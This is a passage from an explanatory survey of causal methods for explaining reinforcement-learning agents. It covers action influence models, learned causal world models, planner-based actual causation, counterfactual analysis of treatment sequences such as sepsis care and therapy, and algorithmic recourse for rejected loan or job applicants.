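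Madumal and colleagues tested how well the equations match the agent's behaviour by using them to predict its next action. They calculated how far each action would move the variable it affects and predicted the action with the largest effect. Across six tasks, accuracy ranged from about 57% in BipedalWalker, where the agent controls a two-legged robot, to 94.7% in StarCraft. BipedalWalker is hard for the method because its actions are continuous quantities instead of separate choices. The StarCraft accuracy is far above the 25% expected from random guessing among four actions, but it comes from a game with only nine variables, and the researchers had to assume that its relationships are linear, which they call a strong assumption.

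### A purpose the agent may not have

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, raises the main objection to these explanations. The equations describe the environment, not the policy, so they show why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. Suppose an agent builds a depot whenever the game clock reaches a full minute, a habit that happened to help in training. The graph would still connect the depot to a larger army and a defeated opponent. The same graph and equations would also give this explanation for an agent that picked its actions at random.

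The causal chain from a trained agent's action to its goal may show why training encouraged the action, because reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to reward. But the chain is least reliable when the agent makes a mistake, which is when a supervisor most needs to know why it acted. In a study with 120 people, the explanations helped participants predict the agent's actions, but an explanation can improve predictions and still give the wrong reason for an action.

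The follow-up therefore adds a decision tree that imitates the policy. The researchers train the tree on recorded states and actions, and limit it to as many leaves as there are actions so that people can read it. In one StarCraft example, the tree chooses a depot because the agent has four army units and one barracks. The method then keeps only the variables that also lie on the causal chain from the action to the reward. The explanation keeps army units but drops barracks, which are not on the chain that starts with depots. This makes the explanation more coherent but removes a variable that the tree used to make the choice.

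For why-not questions, the method changes the values that the tree tests until the tree selects the other action. In one case, the agent has three barracks and builds a depot. The tree would select barracks if their number fell just below 2, so the explanation is that the agent already has enough barracks. The action influence model answered the same question by citing a shortage of depots. The two examples use different game states, but the methods also differ, since the action influence model identifies what the base lacks, while the tree shows what would have changed the imitated policy's choice.

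The researchers made another change after collecting 240 explanations of StarCraft agents' actions from 30 people. The participants often mentioned what the agent would do later, saying, for instance, that it builds barracks so that it can train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, where one event enables a second, which causes a third. For example, a storm leaves water on the road, the water freezes overnight and somebody slips on the ice. To include such chains, the researchers trained a neural network to predict the later action that depends most on the current one. An explanation can then be that the agent trains a marine because it has fewer than the optimal 18 units and because this will enable an attack. However, the network learns from the order of the agent's past actions, and one action can regularly follow another without depending on it.

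The tree predicted the agents' actions better than the causal equations did in all six tasks.

| Task | Causal equations, best of three types of regression | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar (driving up a hill) | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi (carrying passengers) | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| BipedalWalker (walking) | 56.9% | 68.0% |
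| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

A tree with no size limit was little more accurate on most tasks and less accurate in StarCraft, at 86.0%, so keeping the tree readable reduces accuracy very little. But the tree is an imitation of the policy, and even one that predicts nearly every action may use different variables than the policy does, so the explanation can give the wrong reasons for an action.

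### Learning the graph and simulating the policy

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) replaces the hand-drawn graph with one that an algorithm learns from the agent's experience. A statistical test checks whether each variable at one step helps to predict each variable at the next, given all the other values at the earlier step. If it does, the graph gets an arrow between them. Neural networks then learn the equations, along with weights for how much each variable matters under a given action. Removing the links with low weights leaves a graph for that action. Because the networks calculate the weights from the action, the method also works for continuous actions, such as the thrust of an engine.

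Yu and colleagues tested this in an artificial environment with misleading correlations. Their method identified the true dependencies with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a version that kept every possible arrow and relied on the weights alone. In StarCraft, keeping every arrow led to nonsensical claims, such as that the number of depots grows naturally with time.

To explain an action, the method uses the learned model to simulate the next few steps, with the agent's own policy choosing the later actions. It then traces every path from the action to the reward. In a StarCraft task where the agent earns a point for each marine, these paths show two reasons to build a supply depot. The agent can't build barracks without one, and the number of depots limits how many marines it can have.

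Simulating the policy answers part of the objection. If an agent never went on to build barracks, its explanation would not include them as a reason for the depot. But the simulation uses the policy only for steps after the action being explained, so the chain still doesn't show what led the agent to build the depot. Yu and colleagues argue that explanations are more faithful when the same model also generates practice data for training the agent. The policy then reflects the model's representation of the environment, although the agent does not use the model when it acts.

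The learned graph can also miss real effects. In StarCraft, more workers bring in more money, but the graph had no arrow from workers to money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent rarely trying to build more workers during training. In a lunar landing task, the graph had no arrows leading to whether the lander comes to rest, and they concluded that coming to rest was not an important consideration for the policy. The StarCraft result is a reason to doubt that conclusion, since the lunar landing agent may also have produced too little data. People still have to choose the variables, and Yu and colleagues reduced the hundreds that the StarCraft interface provides to six.

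### Putting the planner inside the model

Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, model the calculation that produces the agent's choice instead of the world in which it acts. Their agents are planners, which have an explicit Markov decision process and calculate a policy from it. The planner gives each state a value, which is the total discounted reward it expects from that state onwards:

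V(s) = max over a: Σ over s′: T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s is the state, a is an action, s′ is a possible next state, T gives the probability of reaching s′, R is the reward and γ is the discount factor. The planner chooses the action with the highest expected total discounted reward. Nashed and colleagues represent this calculation as an SCM in which rewards and transition probabilities determine the values, and the values determine the action. They can change one reward, recalculate the policy and see whether the action changes. A simpler SCM keeps the policy fixed and treats the features of the current state as possible causes of the action.

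In one example, a robot moves around a grid with four goals, each with its own reward, and breaks down if it goes too long without repairs. In one case, it turns left mainly because it is close to a breakdown. If it headed straight for one particular goal, it would break down on the way.

In two further cases, the robot starts from the same square and again turns left, but for different reasons. When a repair costs one point, the rewards for goals 1 and 3 both cause the choice. When a repair earns two points, the reward for goal 1 no longer matters, because the robot plans to repair itself over and over and never visit that goal. The analysis reveals a badly designed reward, whereas a graph of where a left turn can lead might suggest that the robot is heading for goal 1.

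Transition probabilities can be causes too, since some of the robot's moves have uncertain results. The method can also be used to identify relevant future states. In one case, the paths that contribute most to the value of turning left lead to goal 1, even though the most likely result of the turn leads to goal 2.

Nashed and colleagues use the version of actual causation that lets other variables take values they did not actually have, and they rank causes by responsibility. The responsibility of a cause is 1 / (1 + k), where k is the number of other variables that must change before the cause makes a difference. For the 85-year-old patient with kidney disease, changing the disease changes the dose only if age changes too, so k is 1 and the disease and age each have a responsibility of 1/2. Their algorithm, MeanRESP, averages such scores over many combinations of changes. In the robot case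 above, the short time before a breakdown scored 0.85 and the robot's position scored 0.68.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of this work, shows how close these scores are to Shapley values. When MeanRESP samples combinations instead of checking them all, its expected score is a Shapley value in which changes count for less if they depend on many other changes. MeanRESP therefore does much the same job as attribution methods that explain the decision rule alone when the possible causes are only the features of the current state. It can also score a group of variables together, but the larger gain comes from treating rewards and transition probabilities as causes.

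These results are exact only if the planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead and its variables have a limited set of values. For other problems, the method cuts off the graph at some horizon or relies on sampling. Explanations in terms of future states are always approximate. Changing a state's value directly would contradict the equation above, so the method ranks future states by how much they contribute to the current one.

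This approach answers the objection about purposes most directly, because it counts a reward as a cause only if changing that reward would change the planner's choice. But the planner must have explicit rewards and transition probabilities. A neural network trained by model-free reinforcement learning doesn't represent these separately, so Nashed and colleagues can examine only how its inputs affect its actions. Even for a planner, the analysis covers the planner's model of the world. If the transition probabilities in that model are wrong, they may still correctly explain why the robot turned left, but the robot may not end up where the planner predicted.

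## What would have happened otherwise: counterfactuals over a sequence of decisions

Knowing why an agent acted doesn't tell us whether another action would have turned out better. Suppose an intensive care patient dies after two days of treatment that an agent recommended, and her family asks whether a different treatment would have saved her. A hospital with a good model of the disease could simulate a new patient who starts in the same condition and receives the other treatment. The result would describe such patients in general, but it would ignore how she responded to treatment. If her blood pressure collapsed on the first night despite a drug that stabilises most patients, something about her or her infection probably made her unusually hard to treat.

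A structural counterfactual keeps the background factors as the record suggests they were and changes only the treatment. The alternative course therefore matches the record exactly until the first changed action, whereas a fresh simulation can differ from the record at the first step.

To calculate such a counterfactual, researchers write each step of a Markov decision process as an equation:

next state ← f(state, action, u)

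where u stands for all the background factors that affect this step. In the blood-pressure clinic, one reading was enough to work out the background factor. Usually it isn't, because researchers know only the probability of each next state, and many different functions f produce the same probabilities. Experiments can show what a treatment does to other patients, but as Deng and colleagues point out, it is generally impossible to collect data on the course of events that didn't happen. Developers can rerun a language-model agent from a recorded step, but nobody can rerun a patient.

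### One patient and two treatments

In a hypothetical trial, treatment A helps 30% of patients and treatment B helps 60%. One patient received A, which didn't help, and the family wants to know how likely B would have been to help.

The answer depends on the share of patients whom both treatments would help, which the trial can't measure because each patient receives only one. If that share is x, then the share whom only B would help is 0.6 − x. A fails for 0.7 of patients, so the chance that B would have helped a patient for whom A failed is (0.6 − x) / 0.7. The trial results are consistent with any x from 0 to 0.3.

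| Of every 100 patients | Both would help | Only A would help | Only B would help | Neither would help | Chance that B would have helped a patient whom A failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B helps everyone whom A helps | 30 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 30/70 = 0.43 |
| The two effects are independent | 18 | 12 | 42 | 28 | 42/70 = 0.60 |
| No patient benefits from both | 0 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 60/70 = 0.86 |

The chance that B helps a new patient is 0.6. For this patient, the failure of A might be a sign that the illness is hard to treat, in which case the chance falls to 0.43. The failure might also be no evidence at all, or a sign that the illness is a kind that B suits.

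A doctor who tells the family that B would have worked goes beyond the evidence, because even at the highest figure B would have had a one-in-seven chance of failing. "B would probably have worked" is true if the effects of A and B are independent, but false if B helps everyone whom A helps. A larger trial would not settle which of these is the case. The doctor can say that B helps more patients than A, and that B would have had at least a 43% chance of helping this one.

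### The Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed a way to get a single answer even when a step can have many outcomes. Their model uses this equation:

next state ← the s′ with the highest value of log P(s′ | s, a) + g(s′)

The score of each possible next state s′ is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number g(s′). The state with the highest score occurs. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution so that each state occurs with exactly its given probability.

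To calculate a counterfactual, the method draws sets of random numbers that produce the recorded next state. It keeps those numbers, replaces the probabilities with those for the other action and checks which next state results. Repeating this many times gives a probability for each alternative outcome.

Oberst and Sontag chose this model because it has a property they call counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i occurred. Another action could have led to outcome j instead only if

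p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ

where p is an outcome's probability under the actual action and p′ its probability under the other one. In other words, switching actions must favour j more than it favours i.

In one of their examples, an action leads to four outcomes with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and outcome 2 occurs. Another action would have given probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Some causal models that fit these figures imply that outcome 3 would have occurred under the other action, although that action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Stability rules this out, so only outcome 4 could have replaced outcome 2.

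With two outcomes, stability implies that B would help everyone whom A helps. The Gumbel-max model therefore gives the family the lowest figure in the table, 3/7 or about 0.43. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can test the stability assumption, and it can fail. For example, if A and B are antibiotics that kill different bacteria, the patients whom A helps may be those whom B would not help.

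The researchers tested the model on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulated patients have four vital signs and can receive antibiotics, mechanical ventilation and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. The researchers used a near-optimal policy to treat 1,000 patients, then removed blood sugar and diabetes from the records. They estimated the transition probabilities from the remaining data and trained a new policy on them. The new policy scored higher than the original on two standard methods for evaluating a policy from old records, but it did much worse when the researchers ran it in the simulator.

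The average over the counterfactual outcomes was similarly overoptimistic, because it relied on the same faulty transition probabilities. But the counterfactuals also included predictions about individual patients, which a doctor can check against their charts. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. In one case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low, and the model wrongly predicted a quick discharge. This prediction was specific enough for a reviewer to find the mistake. The model had no data on blood sugar and had learned that patients whose other three vital signs are normal usually go home once treatment stops.

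### Finding the few decisions that mattered

A doctor reviewing a long treatment learns little from an alternative that changes every decision. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) presents a method for finding the best alternative that changes at most k of the recorded actions.

They use the Gumbel-max model to calculate counterfactual transition probabilities for each step of the episode, and then work backwards from the last step. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest total reward one could expect over the last r steps, starting from state s with at most c changes still allowed. It is the larger of two quantities:

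- keeping the recorded action a: R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × h(s′, r − 1, c)
- switching to the best other action b: R(s, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, b) × h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

Here R is the reward, P is the counterfactual probability for that step, and each sum runs over the possible next states s′. Switching uses up one change, and when none are left, only the recorded action is available. This technique, called dynamic programming, solves each small problem once and reuses the answer instead of checking every possible sequence. The result is a policy rather than a fixed list of changes, because the best later changes can depend on how the alternative episode unfolds.

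Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to records of 73 people who had each received up to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was the severity of symptoms on a five-level scale, and the action was the theme of the session. Most of the possible gains were small, with the expected outcome improving by more than 3% for only 20% of the patients. The researchers concluded that most therapists had chosen almost optimally.

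For one patient, up to three changes would have improved the expected outcome by 9.5%. The method replaced some sessions on cognitive restructuring, in which patients learn to question negative thoughts, with behavioural activation, which gets them to take up activities again. It did so especially around the time the patient's symptoms began to worsen after an earlier recovery. A clinical psychology researcher who worked on the original trial found this sensible, because restructuring is very hard to apply when symptoms are severe.

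One expert's approval of one case is encouraging, but it can't confirm that the patient would have done better. The transition probabilities came from only 73 people, and the model assumes that nothing beyond the severity score influenced both the therapist's choice and the patient's progress. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on the choice of causal model.

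A five-level scale is too coarse for intensive care, where vital signs vary continuously. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, handle such cases by assuming that exactly one value of the background factors fits each recorded step. Each alternative sequence of actions then leads to a single course of events. However, dynamic programming no longer works, because nearly every sequence leads to states that no other sequence reaches, so there are no earlier answers to reuse. They prove that finding the best sequence is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

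The method uses A*, a search algorithm that follows the most promising sequences first. A* needs an upper limit on how much reward each partial sequence could still earn. To calculate this limit, the method assumes that two patients with similar vital signs, the same treatment and the same background factors will continue to have similar vital signs. Under this assumption, the search is guaranteed to find the best alternative. For 12 steps and three changes, more than 3 million sequences are possible, but the search took about as much work as checking 7,400.

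Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez ran it on the hospital records of 15,992 patients with sepsis, whose doctors could adjust vasopressors and intravenous fluids every four hours. They measured outcomes by adding up a standard organ failure score over each patient's stay. With three changes allowed, the median improvement was 5%, and for 176 patients it was at least 15%. They suggest that experts look closely at those 176 cases. This is more modest than declaring that the doctors made mistakes. It is also safer, because if a doctor withheld fluids for a reason missing from the records, the method could wrongly present that decision as an error.

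### Ranges instead of a single answer

Each of these methods gets its answer by committing to one kind of causal model. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, instead calculate the lowest and highest probabilities that any compatible causal model allows. With no further assumptions, their formulas give the same range for the two treatments as the table:

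lowest: (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.7 = 0.43

highest: 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86

Over a long episode, the uncertainty at each step compounds until the overall range is too wide to be useful. Lally and colleagues therefore add two assumptions, stability and what they call counterfactual monotonicity. Counterfactual monotonicity means that the outcome that occurred is at least as likely in the counterfactual as it would be for a new case, and that an outcome that could have occurred but didn't is no more likely than it would be for a new case.

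The Gumbel-max model can violate monotonicity. In one example, it raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.65 for a state that could have occurred but didn't.

With both assumptions, the range for the two treatments narrows to 0.43 to 0.60. A could have helped this patient but didn't, so the chance that B would have helped can't exceed 0.6, the chance for a new patient. Lally and colleagues apply stability only to the outcome that occurred, here the failure of A. Stability therefore doesn't imply that B would help everyone whom A helps, and the result is still a range instead of a single value.

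Earlier exact methods had to solve optimisation problems that grew exponentially with the number of states and actions. Lally and colleagues proved that short formulas give the same ranges, and computing them was 4 to 251 times as fast as using the Gumbel-max model. They then used the ranges to find the alternative policy with the best worst-case reward.

In a sepsis simulator, this policy had an average worst-case reward of 1,660, compared with −85 for the policy chosen with the Gumbel-max model. A method that maximises the worst case will necessarily do better on this measure, but the size of the gap shows how badly the Gumbel-max policy can perform if its causal model is wrong. But the cautious policy often repeats the recorded actions when it can't guarantee an improvement, and for one simulated patient whose treatment had gone very badly, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average.

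The transition probabilities are also only estimates. If the trial had measured each treatment's success rate to within 5 percentage points, the range without extra assumptions would widen to between 0.31 and 1. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) allows for this uncertainty too, by searching for the fewest changes of action that would have achieved a chosen expected reward under every causal model and every set of probabilities that the data support.

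In one test, an agent crossing a grid walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept it out of the fire on most alternative paths, but it would never have reached its goal. With two changes, it would have reached the goal on over 60% of the alternative paths. The number of decisions a reviewer should count as responsible therefore depends on which better outcome they have in mind. Lally and colleagues describe these minimal sets of changes as a counterpart to actual causes when the background factors are unknown.

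The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were necessary. A reviewer who relied on it could blame a single decision even though correcting it alone would not reliably have prevented the failure.

### Dividing an effect between doctor, AI and patient

When several agents act in turn, changing one action also changes what the others do next. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulated hospital in which an AI recommends treatments for sepsis and a clinician can override them. In one episode, the treatment fails, but it would have succeeded with probability 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors instead of ventilation.

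To explain this figure, they first calculate the probability of success if the AI and the clinician had behaved from then on as they would have after the override, but the patient's body had not responded to the override itself. This probability is 0.374, which is the part of the effect that passes through later decisions. Letting the patient's body respond as well adds the remaining 0.446.

The order of these calculations matters. If we instead measure the effect on the patient separately, keeping all later decisions as recorded, the two parts may not add up to the whole. This happened in a test with agents delivering objects on a grid.

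Triantafyllou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI, and the AI receives the larger share. They suggest this could help apportion blame. A clinician should be able to predict how a drug will affect a patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will react to the override. Leaving out the AI's share for this reason reduces the clinician's blame for the action from 100% to 73.5%.

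A figure like 73.5% looks more certain than it is. To get a single number, the researchers assume that the background factors are independent and satisfy a monotonicity condition. No data from the episode can confirm these assumptions. The researchers accept that such assumptions often fail in practice and suggest using ranges instead, though these would take longer to compute.

### Keeping the laws and changing the past

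All of these counterfactuals set an action from outside, even if nothing in the circumstances would have led to it. A backtracking counterfactual leaves every equation in place and supposes the background factors were different. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gave the first general formal account of these counterfactuals in structural causal models.

If we backtrack from a dose of 15 for the blood-pressure patient who received 10 units, we infer that the patient was sicker and get a pressure of 150, whereas setting the dose to 15 from outside gives 130. Usually, more than one history could have led to the supposed event. For example, if the doctors sometimes make mistakes, the dose equation becomes dose ← 7.5 + severity / 4 + error.

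| History | Severity | Error | Dose | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 10 | 0 | 10 | 140 |
| The doctor made a mistake | 10 | 5 | 15 | 130 |
| The patient was sicker | 30 | 0 | 15 | 150 |
| Some of each | 20 | 2.5 | 15 | 140 |

Von Kügelgen and colleagues choose among these histories, or average over them, by adding a probability distribution that typically favours background factors close to the actual ones. Someone must decide how easily each factor could have been different, and that decision can change the answer.

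A backtracking counterfactual is useful to an overseer diagnosing a failure. If a monitoring agent didn't raise an alarm, setting the alarm to "on" from outside shows what the alarm would have achieved, but not why the agent didn't raise it. A backtracking counterfactual shows what would have had to be different earlier for the same policy to raise the alarm, such as a working sensor or a higher reading. If no values of the background factors lead to an alarm, the counterfactual has no solution, and the overseer has found a situation the policy can't handle.

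People seem to switch between the two kinds of reasoning in a similar way. In experiments that von Kügelgen and colleagues cite, participants were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, and most did not backtrack when asked about its effects.

Backtracking also requires less causal knowledge, since it depends only on which values result from each setting of the background factors. If two variables always match, backtracking gives the same answers whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first or a third factor causes both. It therefore can't show an overseer what would happen if someone overrode the agent.

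## What would change the outcome: recourse through interventions

When a bank refuses someone a loan, that person usually cares more about what to do next than about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the bank's model approves applicants whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. One applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank, for a weighted total of $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 with the same balance, or a balance of $30,000 with the same salary.

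Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use this example to show that people who follow such advice may change more than they need to. They suppose that people like this applicant save 30% of their salary, so a higher salary also brings a higher balance. If the salary rises to $85,000, the balance rises to $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The applicant therefore needs a raise of about 13%, rather than the 33% in the nearest counterfactual.

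### Changes that people can make

A nearest counterfactual may also require an impossible change, such as becoming younger. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) therefore restricts the search to "actionable" inputs, which a person can change. Some of these inputs can change in only one direction, such as whether a person has a doctorate.

Their method handles models that add up weighted inputs, as the bank's does. It uses integer programming, a technique for finding the best combination of separate choices, to find the easiest permitted change or prove that none exists. An ordinary counterfactual search can't prove this, because it may have missed a change that would work. The method can also list several alternatives, each sufficient by itself. Ustun and colleagues suggest that US lenders add such a list to the notices they must already send to rejected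 applicants.

In tests on the records of 30,000 credit card clients, routine choices in building a model took recourse away from some people. Developers often keep a model simple by penalising it for using many inputs. Stronger penalties hardly changed the model's accuracy, but they removed actionable inputs, and some people could then do nothing to obtain credit. These people were held back by an input that recorded whether they had ever defaulted on a loan. A developer could restore recourse by recording instead whether a person had defaulted recently.

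For people who still had recourse, the median required change nearly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.39. A value of 0.20 means that a person must move at least one input by 20 percentile points, for example from the 50th percentile to the 70th.

### When one change brings others

Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that a person might follow the advice and still fail, after unknowingly changing an input the advice didn't mention. This can easily happen in the salary example, because a raise changes the balance whether or not the applicant intends it. Karimi and colleagues therefore search for an intervention in a structural causal model instead of a change to the list of inputs. In the table, h is the bank's model and x is the applicant's current inputs.

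| | Advice from the nearest counterfactual | Causal recourse |
|---|---|---|
| Search for | a change δ to the inputs | an intervention A on one or more variables |
| Minimise | cost(δ; x) | cost(A; x) |
| Inputs afterwards | x + δ | x_A, the structural counterfactual under A |
| Condition for success | h(x + δ) is favourable | h(x_A) is favourable |
| Further limits | δ is feasible and x + δ is plausible | A is feasible and x_A is plausible |

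The three steps of abduction, action and prediction give x_A. The savings equation is balance ← 0.3 × salary + u, and the applicant's current figures imply that u is 2,500. Setting the salary to 85,000 and keeping u fixed gives a balance of 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000.

Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a nearest counterfactual is, in general, guaranteed to work if and only if the variables a person changes have no effects on other inputs. Raising the balance to $30,000 works exactly as predicted because the balance affects no other input. The salary affects the balance, so an applicant who raises their salary to $100,000 ends up with a balance of $32,500 and a total of $262,500, far more than necessary. Karimi and colleagues also prove that causal recourse never takes more effort than feasible advice from the nearest counterfactual, when that advice works. Both results assume that the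 causal model is correct.

Side effects can also work against a person. In an example from Plečko and colleagues, a lender approves a cash loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1, in arbitrary units. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so the nearest counterfactual is an income of 1.5. But people who earn more also tend to spend more. If spending rises by α for each extra unit of income, a rise of δ is enough when

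(1 + δ) − (0.5 + αδ) ≥ 1

which means that δ must be at least 0.5 / (1 − α). With α = 0.6, the applicant needs a rise of 1.25, which brings income to 2.25 and spending to 1.25. Someone who followed the original advice would have an income of 1.5 and spend 0.8, and the lender would refuse the loan again. Once α reaches 1, spending keeps pace with income and no raise is ever enough.

The applicant could make the original advice work by holding spending at 0.5 while income rises. But that is a second intervention that takes its own effort, and the nearest counterfactual doesn't include it. An adviser who knows α can compare a larger raise alone with a smaller raise plus a strict budget.

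Karimi and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man classified as a risky customer, the nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. Under causal recourse, he would wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten his repayment period from 24 to 22 months. This took 42% less effort by the researchers' measure. Across 50 people, nearest counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort than causal recourse when the bank's model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. The researchers chose the causal graph and fitted its equations, so these differences are real only if their causal model is right, and an applicant or a bank will rarely be certain of that.

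Recourse also depends on how an action changes the variables. An intervention do(X = x) replaces a variable's equation, but many real actions add to whatever the equation produces. If the applicant's family contributes $5,000 to the balance, the applicant can still save 30% of any raise. An insulin injection likewise adds to a patient's insulin without switching off the body's own regulation. Some variables change only through their causes. People can't set their own credit scores, for example, but may raise them by saving more. A single action can also change several inputs at once, as when a new job raises a person's income but resets their length of employment.

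### Unequal costs of recourse

One rejected applicant may have to change much more than another to reverse a model's decision. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on 112,500 records and another on the same records without people under 35, to imitate a lender with little data on young adults. They set both models to approve the same share of applicants. For young adults, the median cost of recourse, a measure of how hard the required changes are, was 0.14 with the full data and 0.66 without their age group. In a separate test, they trained a model on 1,000 German loan records with gender left out. Men and women with the same true outcome and similar predicted risk could still have different costs of recourse.

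These comparisons still assume that each input changes independently, which can hide unfairness. A second loan applicant might have the same salary and balance as the first but support relatives and be able to save only 10% of any raise. Both applicants have the same nearest counterfactuals. But each extra dollar of salary adds $2.50 to the first applicant's total and only $1.50 to the second's, so the first needs a raise of $10,000 and the second needs about $16,700. An auditor would miss this difference without a causal model of how each applicant saves.

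### Changing the person or only the score

In one example from Ustun and colleagues, the changes recommended to a 28-year-old include going from no bills paid 60 to 89 days late to one. The advice follows correctly from the model's weights, but paying late is unlikely to make anyone a better borrower.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, where following advice changes the model's prediction, from improvement, where it changes the quality the model tries to predict. An action that brings acceptance without improvement is gaming. In their example, a hospital uses a model to estimate whether visitors without a recent test have Covid. A visitor with a cough could take cough drops, report no symptoms and get in while still infectious. Vaccination would lower the actual risk of infection.

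Causal recourse, as Karimi and colleagues define it, doesn't prevent gaming. It takes account of how the inputs affect one another, but it counts any action that changes the prediction as a success. König and colleagues change the condition for success, so that their method looks for the action a that solves

minimise cost(a; x) subject to P(Y after the action = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ γ

Here Y is the real quality, such as being free of infection, and γ is the confidence level someone chooses in advance. The method recommends only actions on causes of Y, because no other action could change Y.

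With a full SCM, the method can estimate the probability of improvement for a particular person. If only the causal graph is known and there are no unobserved confounders, it estimates the probability for people who match that person on everything the action doesn't affect. For a vaccination, these might be people who live in the same postal district. The estimate ignores the person's symptoms, because a vaccination can change them.

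People also want the model to recognise their improvement. Cough drops break the link between symptoms and infection that the model learned. Acting on causes leaves the learned relationship intact if there are no unobserved confounders and the model makes the best possible use of its inputs. König and colleagues derive a minimum probability of acceptance:

P(acceptance) ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

where t is the score that the model requires. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the chance of acceptance is at least 90%. For advice that relies on a full SCM, this guarantee holds only if the decision-maker also uses the SCM and the person's earlier data when reassessing the case.

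They tested the methods on a partly invented dataset about programmers. A person's degree and experience affect their programming skill, which in turn affects their activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. An employer's model predicts skill from degree, experience and GitHub activity. The table gives results for people the model rejected. Causal recourse aimed for a 95% chance of acceptance, and improvement-focused recourse aimed for a 95% chance of improvement.

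| Method | Skilled after following the advice | Accepted by the original model | Accepted by a similar model trained on the same data | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Improvement-focused recourse | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |

The first two methods recommended only changes to people's GitHub profiles, such as adding commits (recorded changes to code). Improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or gaining experience. Its recommendations cost about 100 times as much as those of causal recourse, but that ratio depends on costs the researchers chose: 5 for each extra unit of education or experience and 0.0001 for each extra commit.

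Even where gaming is impossible, aiming at the prediction produces less improvement than aiming at improvement directly. In a dataset where every input was a cause of the target, causal recourse led to improvement for 49% of people at an average cost of 2.44, while improvement-focused recourse did so for 95% at an average cost of 4.08. Causal recourse stops as soon as a person passes the model's threshold, and people at the threshold in this dataset had about an even chance of having the target quality.

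An applicant who needs a job may reasonably prefer the easier route of gaming the model. König and colleagues reply that an employer who promises to accept applicants who do this commits itself to wrong decisions. Without such a promise, the applicant's effort may be wasted when the model changes. They accept that gaming can be justified when the model serves a morally questionable purpose. One could also remove inputs that are easy to game, but this can make the model less accurate because these inputs often predict well.

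Improvement-focused advice can also hide a model's faults. If a Covid model rates someone as high-risk because of a misleading association with their country of origin, advice to get vaccinated may be sound, but it doesn't show them that the model used their origin. König and colleagues recommend giving people who want to contest a decision a separate explanation. A nearest counterfactual works well for this, for example by showing that their predicted risk would have been lower had they come from another country.

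### When many people follow the advice

If many people follow the same advice, they change the data from which the next model learns. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) defines advice as performatively valid if a retrained model still accepts everyone whom the original model would accept after following the advice. This must hold no matter how much of the new data comes from people who followed it.

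In their main example, a company's model has learned that good software engineers tend to have a master's degree or a busy GitHub account. The company could advise a rejected applicant to earn the degree or to make regular commits. The applicant would learn something from the degree, so later models will probably still reward it. But software can generate daily commits automatically. If many applicants use it, GitHub activity no longer indicates ability, the retrained model no longer uses it, and the company rejects them again. Causal recourse can fail in this way too, because it may recommend changing an effect of the target, such as GitHub activity, whenever that is the easiest way to raise the score.

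König and colleagues prove that, without unobserved confounders, advice can become invalid only if it involves changing effects of the target, as in the commits example, or if the decision to give it depends on such effects. In the second case, even advice to get a useful degree can become invalid.

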